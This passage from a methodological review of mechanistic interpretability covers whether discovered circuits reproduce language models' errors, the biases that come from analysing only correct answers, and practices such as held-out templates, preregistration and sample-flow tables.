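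Wang and colleagues' algorithm uses only the names, so it cannot explain why the object would affect the answer. Yet in Moghadasi and Ghaderi's sample, GPT-2 small failed mostly on sentences about keys. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso also found the circuit least accurate on sentences about kisses and necklaces. Moghadasi and Ghaderi note that researchers usually classify language model failures by their symptoms, such as an invalid output format, and rarely look for what the failures have in common inside the model.

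The second route changes the key for the right name. The extension restores five first-layer heads at that name's position, so the name movers copy less from it and the two heads that lower the right name's logit copy more. Copying the changed keys into the original circuit reproduced 35 of the 137 errors, and copying keys from other positions reproduced none. Since the counts for the two routes, 120 and 35, add up to more than 137, at least 18 errors can arise through either route alone.

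In both routes, heads already in the original circuit produce the wrong name when they receive different input. The original circuit was missing influences on those heads, not a separate mechanism for mistakes. This makes Zhang and colleagues' result easier to reconcile with studies that find that the same components contribute to both right and wrong answers.

### Shared components behind right and wrong answers

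Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) made an early comparison of this kind in *Interpretability at Scale*. They asked Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model, to say yes only if a price was within a given range, such as $1.30 to $8.55. They proposed that the model checks the price against the lower and upper limits separately and says yes if it passes both checks.

To test this, Wu and colleagues trained a method to find the parts of a layer's activity that held the two results. They then replaced those parts with their values from another prompt, as in MIB's test for the carried 1. Interchange accuracy is the share of replacements after which the model gave the answer their algorithm predicted. It was 0.86 on the full sample, 0.88 on prompts the model had answered correctly and 0.71 on 1,000 prompts it had answered wrongly. Replacing randomly chosen parts gave about 0.5 in the main experiment. They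 also mapped how interchange accuracy varied across layers and positions in the prompt. The map for the full sample correlated at 0.99 with the map for right answers and at 0.84 with the map for wrong answers.

Wu and colleagues concluded that the model seems to use the same mechanism when it makes a mistake and may narrowly miss the right output. But their algorithm never makes a mistake, so it can't explain the model's errors. If the model wrongly decided that a price was above the lower limit, replacing that result with a correct one from another prompt would also remove the mistake. A high score on wrong answers therefore shows that later layers still respond to the two results as expected, but it doesn't explain why the original answer was wrong. Wu and colleagues recommend modelling the errors in more detail in future work.

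Other studies find that the shared components are less active when the model is wrong. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) examined attention heads shared by different prompts for the same task. Prompts that led to right answers activated more of these heads, and the heads' outputs were larger on average. This correlation does not establish that weak activation caused the errors.

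Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, found a similar but smaller difference. They studied how Llama 3 8B answers prompts such as "226 − 68 =", and identified the circuit using only prompts the model answered correctly. They found many neurons that each follow a simple rule. For example, one makes answers between 150 and 180 more likely when the true result is in that range. No single neuron determines the answer, but together they usually produce the right one.

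They then compared 50 right answers with 50 wrong ones. They first hypothesised that the model fails when too few of these neurons apply to a prompt, but on average more of them applied to the prompts it got wrong. Their second hypothesis was that the neurons give the right answer too little support, and the total support for it was slightly lower on those prompts. But this comparison measured only support for the right answer. The model could also give a wrong answer because other components promote it, as Rai, Moran and colleagues found in their study of closing brackets.

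*Even Heads Fix Odd Errors* (Sandoval, 2025) reports the greatest overlap between the mechanisms behind right and wrong answers. Llama-3.1 8B answered that 9.11 was bigger than 9.8 in a question-and-answer format, but answered correctly in a simpler one. ACDC found the same main connections behind both answers. However, some neurons differed greatly in activity, with one five times as active for the right answer and another four times as active for the wrong one.

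This is weak evidence about errors in general. Only one of the five pairs of numbers that Sandoval tested gave a clear failure in one format and a clear success in the other. In the 1,000 trials of the main question, the model always chose the most likely token, so the trials mostly repeated a single observation. The working prompt in the appendix also has the same "Q:" and "A:" wording that fails every time in the main text. Finally, two circuits can share all their main connections but carry different information. In GPT-2 small, for example, the same name mover head receives different signals depending on the order of the names.

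### Errors that arise late in the computation

A model can complete most of a task correctly and still fail at the last step. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) asked two large models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, to add the atomic numbers of two elements without writing out any steps. They put ten dots between the question and the answer, which gave the models extra positions to compute in. They used the logit lens, which converts activity from an intermediate layer into a ranking of tokens, to see which numbers the models were representing at the dots. DeepSeek V3 answered only 244 of the 1,000 questions correctly, so dropping the wrong answers would have removed about three-quarters of the sample.

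| Model and answer | Questions | Both atomic numbers in top two | Sum in top two | Sum in top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3, right | 244 | 34.0% | 21.7% | 54.1% |
| DeepSeek V3, wrong | 756 | 55.4% | 2.0% | 15.3% |
| Kimi K2, right | 330 | 72.4% | 11.2% | 46.4% |
| Kimi K2, wrong | 670 | 81.8% | 0.7% | 14.0% |

When the models answered wrongly, the two atomic numbers were usually still present but the sum rarely was. Brauer and colleagues conclude that the models recalled the facts but failed to add them. The higher figures for atomic numbers on wrong answers don't show better recall, because the sum rarely took one of the top two places. The sum was still among the top ten numbers for about one wrong answer in seven.

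The pattern was different when the models had to give a letter from a capital city's name. For DeepSeek V3, the city was among the top two decoded words in 58.3% of right answers and 47.9% of wrong ones. For Kimi K2, the figures were 57.5% and 41.6%. Some of the errors seem to come from failing to recall the city.

In other cases, the right answer seems to be present before the model gives a wrong one. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) traced a counting error to a single MLP block that replaced the correct count with a fixed wrong number. This analysis used one prompt per condition, so it doesn't show how often such errors occur. In *Interpretability without actionability* (2026), a probe of a Qwen model's internal activity distinguished hazardous from benign cases very accurately, although the model missed 79 of 144 hazards. Steering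 the model corrected 19 of those misses and disrupted 4 of its 65 correct detections. A probe can find information that the model doesn't use, which may be one reason steering corrected so few misses.

Sometimes a mechanism that usually gives right answers also produces the errors. *The Validation Gap* (Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues, 2025) examines how four small models judge whether a worked solution is valid. The models relied heavily on attention heads in the lower and middle layers that check whether the calculated result matches the final answer. This check catches the mistake in "5 + 8 = 13. Thus, Jane has 16 apples", because the numbers differ. If the solution instead says "5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 16 apples", the numbers match and the model may accept it.

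Bertolazzi and colleagues found their circuits using only pairs of solutions that the model had judged correctly, a filter that removed about 40% of pairs for the weakest model. The resulting explanation still predicts a kind of error that the sample left out. Data from correct answers alone can therefore help explain mistakes when the mechanism for right answers is a shortcut. The models compute the true sum mainly in higher layers, after the matching check. Adding activity from those layers to earlier ones made the models much better at detecting wrong solutions.

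### How far the findings conflict

A circuit can contain most of the components involved in an error and still not reproduce the error. Suppose a circuit includes the components that favour the right name but omits some that favour the wrong one. The table shows, with invented numbers, how much each group adds to the logit difference.

| | Sentence the model gets right | Sentence the model gets wrong |
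|---|---|---|
| Components in the circuit | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| Omitted components | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Full model | 1.5 | −0.1 |

A researcher comparing the two sentences would find the same components at work in both, with weaker support for the right name in the second. But the circuit alone has a positive logit difference in both, so it predicts the right name each time and does not reproduce the model's error. Component overlap and error agreement can therefore give opposite impressions of the same model.

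The numbers also show why it can be hard to name a single cause. In the second sentence, either strengthening the circuit's components or removing the omitted ones would correct the error. It can therefore be accurate to say both that the right answer had too little support and that something else outweighed it. In Zhang and colleagues' first route, the two are connected, because the omitted information changes how the existing heads behave.

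The studies disagree about where errors usually arise. Errors seem to come from weak support for the right answer in some tasks, a missing final step in others, and an unsuitable shortcut when models judge arithmetic solutions. The tasks and models differ so much that these explanations could all be true. None of the studies of shared components tested whether a circuit reproduces the model's particular wrong answers, so their results don't contradict Zhang and colleagues' finding that most circuits don't. Zhang and colleagues traced errors in only one circuit for one task, and it isn't known whether missing context also explains the errors that other circuits fail to reproduce.

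### A procedure for testing circuits on errors

Zhang and colleagues recommend the following steps:

1. Run the full model on every prompt in each data split and separate its right answers from its wrong ones. Use the same division for every circuit, circuit size and kind of ablation.
2. Choose the circuit sizes before the final test. Zhang and colleagues used MIB's ten sizes, with an empty circuit as a control.
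3. Report correct agreement, error agreement and the difference between them at each size. The difference alone can mislead, because it also shrinks when a circuit gets worse at reproducing right answers.
4. If there are more than two possible answers, also report how often the circuit is wrong in any way when the model is wrong. For example, out of 100 model errors, a circuit might give the same wrong answer to 40, a different wrong answer to 25 and the right answer to 35.
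5. State which split the results come from, how many right and wrong answers it contains, how large the circuit is and how the ablation works.

Error agreement is undefined if the model makes no errors and imprecise if it makes only a few. Zhang and colleagues left out MIB's addition and colour questions because the models had made only seven errors on the addition questions and five on the colour questions.

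They regard reproducing errors as a necessary but not sufficient test of a circuit. Their controls are worth adding to the procedure, because a circuit can match more errors for reasons unrelated to the mechanism. For Qwen-2.5 0.5B on the harder science questions, they added a separate constant to the logit of each possible answer. On 169 held-out questions, the circuit's agreement with the model rose from 38.5% to 62.8% where the model was wrong and from 59.3% to 70.3% where it was correct, although the circuit had not changed.

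## When a held-out result still misleads, and what to record

A held-out test misses errors that affect the discovery and test examples alike. These include any errors that come from a choice the researcher made before splitting the sample, such as keeping only correct answers.

### A filter applied before the split

Suppose a model answers 600 of 1,000 prompts correctly, and the mechanism under study operates in 90% of those and 30% of the other 400. A researcher drops the 400 and splits the rest in half. The mechanism will operate in about 270 of the 300 prompts in each half, and the two rates will usually be within 5 percentage points of each other. The second half appears to confirm a rate of about 90%, but the rate across all 1,000 prompts is (540 + 120) / 1,000 = 66%.

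An unfiltered test set shows the difference. If the researcher sets aside 300 prompts at random before dropping any, the model will answer about 180 correctly and 120 incorrectly. The mechanism will operate in about 162 of the correct answers and 36 of the incorrect ones, which is 66% of the test set. Chance can't plausibly explain a drop from 90% to 66% in a sample of that size.

Separate rates for right and wrong answers show where the drop comes from. Here the rate among right answers is still 90%, so the wrong answers account for the whole drop. If the researcher had inflated the original figure by reusing discovery prompts, the rate among right answers would have fallen too. If a paper gives only the 90% and the model's 60% accuracy, readers can work out only that the full-sample rate is between 54% and 94%.

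### Test prompts from the same templates

Prompts that share a template don't count as fully independent evidence. Statisticians estimate the equivalent number of independent prompts as:

n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

Here n is the number of prompts, m is the number per template and r is the correlation between results on prompts from the same template. With 15 templates, 20 prompts from each and r = 0.3, the 300 prompts give about as much information as 45 independent ones. Adding 300 prompts from the same templates raises that number to only about 47, while adding 300 from 15 new templates raises it to about 90.

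*What Does a Bias Head Measure?* (Alam, 2026) shows how strongly a prompt's wording can affect a measurement. Alam audited a method that scores attention heads on a model's responses to find those responsible for social bias, then ablates the highest-scoring ones. In one experiment, Qwen-2.5 7B answered 60 questions, such as whether men or women are more trustworthy, under four sets of instructions. Across all responses, the heads' score had a correlation of −0.76 with response length, which made it appear to measure length instead of bias. Within each set of instructions, the correlations were −0.68, −0.28, −0.03 and 0.22. The choice of instructions alone explained 64% of the variation in the score.

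A test set made from a random half of these responses would probably have shown the same misleading correlation, because both halves would have contained all four instruction templates. A researcher can spot the problem by calculating the result separately for each template. If it varies far more between templates than chance would explain, the test needs new templates.

An error in the labelling rule can also make a held-out result misleading. The method Alam audited uses the same rule to label responses as unfair when choosing heads and when checking whether ablation helped, so testing on new questions doesn't remove an error in that rule. Alam notes that an earlier study of biased heads guarded against this by evaluating its results with a second, independent measure.

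### A test set used more than once

Readers can't tell from the final score whether a researcher tuned on the test set, so researchers need to report how many versions they tested. A much lower score on new prompts from the same source is a sign of this tuning.

Researchers can count their test runs by logging each one automatically. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, also used software to restrict access to the test set. The program opened the set only on an explicit command, blocked repeats of completed runs, and closed the set after three planned runs that differed only in their random seed.

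### Analysis choices made before the split

Researchers usually choose the kind of ablation, the performance measure and the search method before they divide their examples. The same choices then apply to every part of the sample, so agreement between the parts can't show whether another reasonable choice would have led to a different conclusion.

*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) tested this on GPT-2 small and the indirect object task. Mahale took every option from published work and crossed seven choices: the search objective, the kind of ablation, the source of the replacement activity, the performance measure, the size threshold, the prompt wording and the random sample of prompts. A fixed rule then turned each circuit into a short statement of which layers contribute most and how many components take part.

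Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit. The most common statement, in 41% of cases, was that the behaviour comes from many components in early layers. The next most common, in 28%, was that it comes from a few components in late layers. The table shows how often two circuits led to different statements.

| Circuits compared | Pairs with different statements |
|---|---|
| Any two circuits | 73.2% |
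| Same random sample of prompts | 73.1% |
| Same prompt wording | 72.3% |
| Same kind of ablation | 70.1% |
| Same performance measure | 59.4% |
| Same size, with size left out of the statement | 27.1% |
| Random circuits of the same size, with size left out | 38.2% |

In Mahale's results, circuits found on the same prompts disagreed almost as often as circuits found on different ones, so the sample of prompts contributed very little to the disagreement. An ordinary held-out test, which changes only that sample, would have missed nearly all of the variation.

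The 73% figure probably overstates the disagreement between circuits good enough to publish. A third of Mahale's circuits had only 10 of the model's 32,491 connections. Accuracy ranged from 51% to 95% depending on circuit size, and guessing between the two names would give 50%, so some circuits did little better than guessing. Comparing circuits of the same size is fairer. Those circuits agreed more often than random ones did, but they still placed the behaviour in different layers 27% of the time. The study covers one model and one task.

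The circuits are also a selected sample. Mahale's threshold rule rejected 78% of combinations that used one performance measure and 0.3% of those that used another. As a result, one of the four measures accounts for 52% of the circuits instead of 25%. Mahale publishes these counts, so a reader can see how the rejections changed the mix, and also reports that a seventh search objective crashed on every attempt.

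The direct remedy is to run every reasonable combination and report how many agree. Mahale proposes this for companies that might file circuits as technical documentation under the European Union's AI Act. A claim would be acceptable only if it held in at least a set share of combinations. Mahale tried thresholds of 80%, 90% and 95%, and the most common statement, at 41%, met none of them.

A choice can also be too small for anyone to notice. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained transformers to choose the next step in short logical proofs. They compared an ordinary model with one trained with 75% of its weights held at zero. They listed the ten attention heads with the most connections in each model's circuit, then measured how much the two lists overlapped.

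| Rule for heads with equal scores | Overlap, proofs both models got right | Overlap, near misses |
|---|---|---|
| Take them in the software's order | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| Choose at random | 0.03 | 0.03 |

Many heads had equal scores, and the software broke ties in a fixed order that favoured the same heads in both models. This tie-breaking produced most of the apparent similarity. Adding failures to the sample would not have revealed the problem, because it affected near misses and successes alike. More proofs would not have helped either if they produced the same kind of ties. A researcher can find such a problem by checking for equal scores at the cutoff, then breaking the ties at random several times to see whether the result holds.

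An overlap score also needs a random baseline, because a high score can be close to chance. When Sheng and Fu repeated the extraction on a single model, groups of connections overlapped by 0.78–0.80, but in the model with 75% of its weights at zero, random selections of the same size overlapped by 0.75–0.77. Other results were more robust. For example, two versions of the extraction ranked three training conditions in the same order by relative circuit size.

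### Testing a component in a different prompt

A result can hold up on new examples and under different analysis settings and still not support the role a researcher assigns to a component. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, examined attention heads that had passed three common tests. Ablating the heads damaged one kind of task more than others, a simple classifier could decode task information from their activity, and restoring that activity repaired much of the damage. Quirke then asked whether a head's activity could transfer an operation to another prompt.

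One example is how Qwen-2.5 7B answers questions about adding and subtracting clock times. Ablating five heads made the right answers about 6.5 times less likely, compared with at most 1.6 times for other kinds of question. Restoring the leading head's activity over the prompt repaired 82% of the damage from ablating it. Quirke then copied that head's activity from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt. This made the answer to the addition about 3.4 times more likely, which on its own suggests that the head carries the instruction to add.

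A control contradicted this. Copying activity from a prompt that asked for the same operation as the target made that answer about 3.8 times more likely. The head seems to carry general information about the prompt, which shifts several answers at once, rather than the operation itself. New time questions could have confirmed the first three results without revealing this problem. It shows up when a control has as large an effect as the intended change, so a researcher who claims that a head carries an operation needs results from both the transfer and the control.

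Quirke ran the full test on about 8 of 15 combinations of model and task, and none of the heads transferred an operation cleanly, though the test may have missed some that could. A similar intervention with a known task signal raised success from 27% to 80% when the prompt left the task open, but had no effect when the prompt explicitly asked for a different task. Each kind of task also had only 25 items, with fixed templates. The results show that the first three tests don't establish a portable operation, but leave open whether the heads have one.

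### Keeping records of choices and exclusions

Other researchers can check for these problems only if a study records what it did. Alam found a gap in the audit's own files. Rerunning the procedure described in the paper recovered only 3 of the 10 heads stored for Qwen. Alam had chosen the stored heads with an earlier version of the labelling rule and a different reference vector, the direction against which the method scores each head's output. Changing only the reference vector recovered 7 of the 10, and the saved score maps reproduced all 10.

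The discrepancy affected a result. Alam reports that ablating the stored heads changed the rate of unfair answers by 1 percentage point, well within chance, while ablating the heads that the described reference vector selects raised it by 11 points. Without the saved maps, a reader trying to reproduce the first result could have found the second and been unable to explain the difference.

Researchers also need to record the outputs they exclude after an intervention. In Llama-3.1 8B, ablating one set of heads appeared to reduce unfair answers by 13 points, which is the effect the audited method is meant to have. But the ablation had damaged the text, and the rate left out 25 of the 80 responses because Alam's labelling rule couldn't classify them as fair or unfair. Alam discarded the result because the study rejected any condition with more than 20% unclassifiable responses.

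A missing selection rule is harder to fix afterwards. In *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents*, Raval, Shenoy and Vaidheeswaran (2026) acknowledge that they can't rule out cherry-picking, because their logs don't record in enough detail how they chose their cases.

The essential record for a study that analyses only correct answers is a file with one row per prompt. Each row should give the prompt's template, the model's answer, the scoring result, the set the researcher assigned the prompt to and the reason for any exclusion. Anyone with this file can add the wrong answers back into the analysis, try another scoring rule or compare templates.

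### What preregistration adds

A researcher with a held-out set can still change the measure, the filter or the definition of success after the test. Preregistration makes such changes visible because the researcher publishes or time-stamps the hypotheses, exclusions and analysis before seeing the results.

Eftekharizadeh tested whether a model that explains its answer reuses the information that led to that answer. Each question came with a sentence saying an expert favoured a particular wrong option, which made the models much more likely to choose that option. Eftekharizadeh then erased the part of the model's activity that encoded the expert's choice and measured how the start of the explanation changed, on a scale where 1 is the effect of actually changing the expert's choice.

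In Llama-3.2 1B, the effect was 0.0018 on the selection set, with a 95% interval of 0.0003 to 0.0035. On the test set it was −0.0006, with an interval of −0.0013 to 0.0001. A researcher free to stop after the selection set could have reported a small but statistically significant effect, but the plan had already specified that the test set would decide the result.

The plan also set conditions for a positive result. The effect had to differ from zero, and each of two control edits, which carried no information about the expert's choice, had to produce an effect reliably less than half as large. In a second experiment, which replaced the information instead of erasing it, Llama-3.2 1B met every condition. A separate check then found that the real edit was about 3 times as large as one control edit and 12 times as large as the other, which could explain its larger effect. Eftekharizadeh reported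 both the pass and the size difference and did not change the conditions. Preregistration made it easier to trust that the result was reported as it happened, but it did not correct for the difference in edit size.

A plan should also say when the researcher will apply each filter. Eftekharizadeh kept both the questions on which a model followed the expert and those on which it resisted, because the expert's opinion affects which group a question falls into. The same issue arises if a researcher filters for correctness again after changing a prompt or ablating a head. The two conditions then contain different examples, so comparing them mixes the effect of the change with the effect of the filter. Recording correctness once, on the unmodified model and the original prompts, keeps the examples the same in both conditions.

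Plans often have to change, so researchers should record the changes too. Mahale kept a dated list of departures from the plan and noted whether each decision came before or after seeing the affected result. Mahale also drafted two abstracts in advance, one for each possible outcome.

### Auditing published claims

Two peer-reviewed studies can reach opposite conclusions about the same behaviour without either containing an obvious error. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes such a case, in which a third study found that both were partly right but that their methods made the results impossible to compare. The paper proposes a public platform where researchers would post replications, criticisms and negative results that don't fit into papers, and turn the lessons into guidelines that anyone could challenge.

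The platform would link each claim to the experiments and assumptions behind it. If someone found a fault in one experiment, the platform would alert people who follow the claims that depend on that experiment. To guard against cherry-picking, Lan and colleagues recommend reporting negative cases and evaluating on random portions of the data or on complete portions, which would include the wrong answers.

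The proposal is untested and relies on researchers doing checks that currently bring them little credit. Lan and colleagues suggest public reviewing portfolios as an incentive. They also warn that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour. Without a record of the dropped prompts, an auditor could confirm that a result based only on correct answers is reproducible, but could not measure how much the filter changed it.

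### A sample-flow table

A short table can account for every example. This one is for an invented study that starts with 1,060 prompts from 30 templates and assigns whole templates to each set. For simplicity, the model's accuracy is the same in all three sets.

| Stage | All prompts | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts generated | 1,060 | – | – |
| Duplicates removed | 40 | – | – |
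| Prompts with two acceptable answers removed | 20 | – | – |
| Full sample | 1,000 | 600 | 400 |
| Discovery set, 15 templates | 500 | 300 | 200 |
| Validation set, 6 templates | 200 | 120 | 80 |
| Test set, 9 templates | 300 | 180 | 120 |
| Test prompts with unusable output after ablation | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Test prompts measured | 280 | 170 | 110 |
| Mechanism operates | 186 | 153 | 33 |

The first two removals happen before the researcher runs the model, so they can't depend on its answers. The mechanism operates in 90% of the measured test prompts that the model answers correctly and 30% of those it answers incorrectly. Weighting those rates by the model's accuracy gives 66% for the full sample. Because of the 20 unusable outputs, the test-set rate could be as low as 62%, if the mechanism operated in none of them, or as high as 69%, if it operated in all of them.

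The researcher should also state the scoring rule, the date of the analysis plan and the number of times anyone ran the test. For circuits, Sheng and Fu recommend reporting the type of circuit, the extraction rule and threshold, the treatment of ties, the random baseline and the level at which the study compares circuits.

### Questions for a paper that reports only correct examples

A reader without such a table can still look for the following:

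- **How many examples did the filter remove, and what counted as wrong?** The filter can't change a rate by more than the share of examples it removed.
- **Did the model have to answer altered prompts correctly as well?** If so, its accuracy on the original prompts understates how many examples the filter removed.
- **What did the removed examples have in common?** A concentration in one template, object or level of difficulty suggests that the filter changed the kind of task under study.
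- **Did the researchers split the data before or after filtering?** Reserving a test set first doesn't help if they later filter that set too.
- **How many templates did the test use, and how many were new?** Thousands of prompts from three familiar templates are weak evidence about other wording.
- **What else did the researchers try?** The paper should give the number of circuits, measures and settings they compared, and say which they chose in advance.
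- **Could someone else recover the wrong answers?** The original prompts, model version and scoring code are usually enough to run the model again and measure what the study left out.
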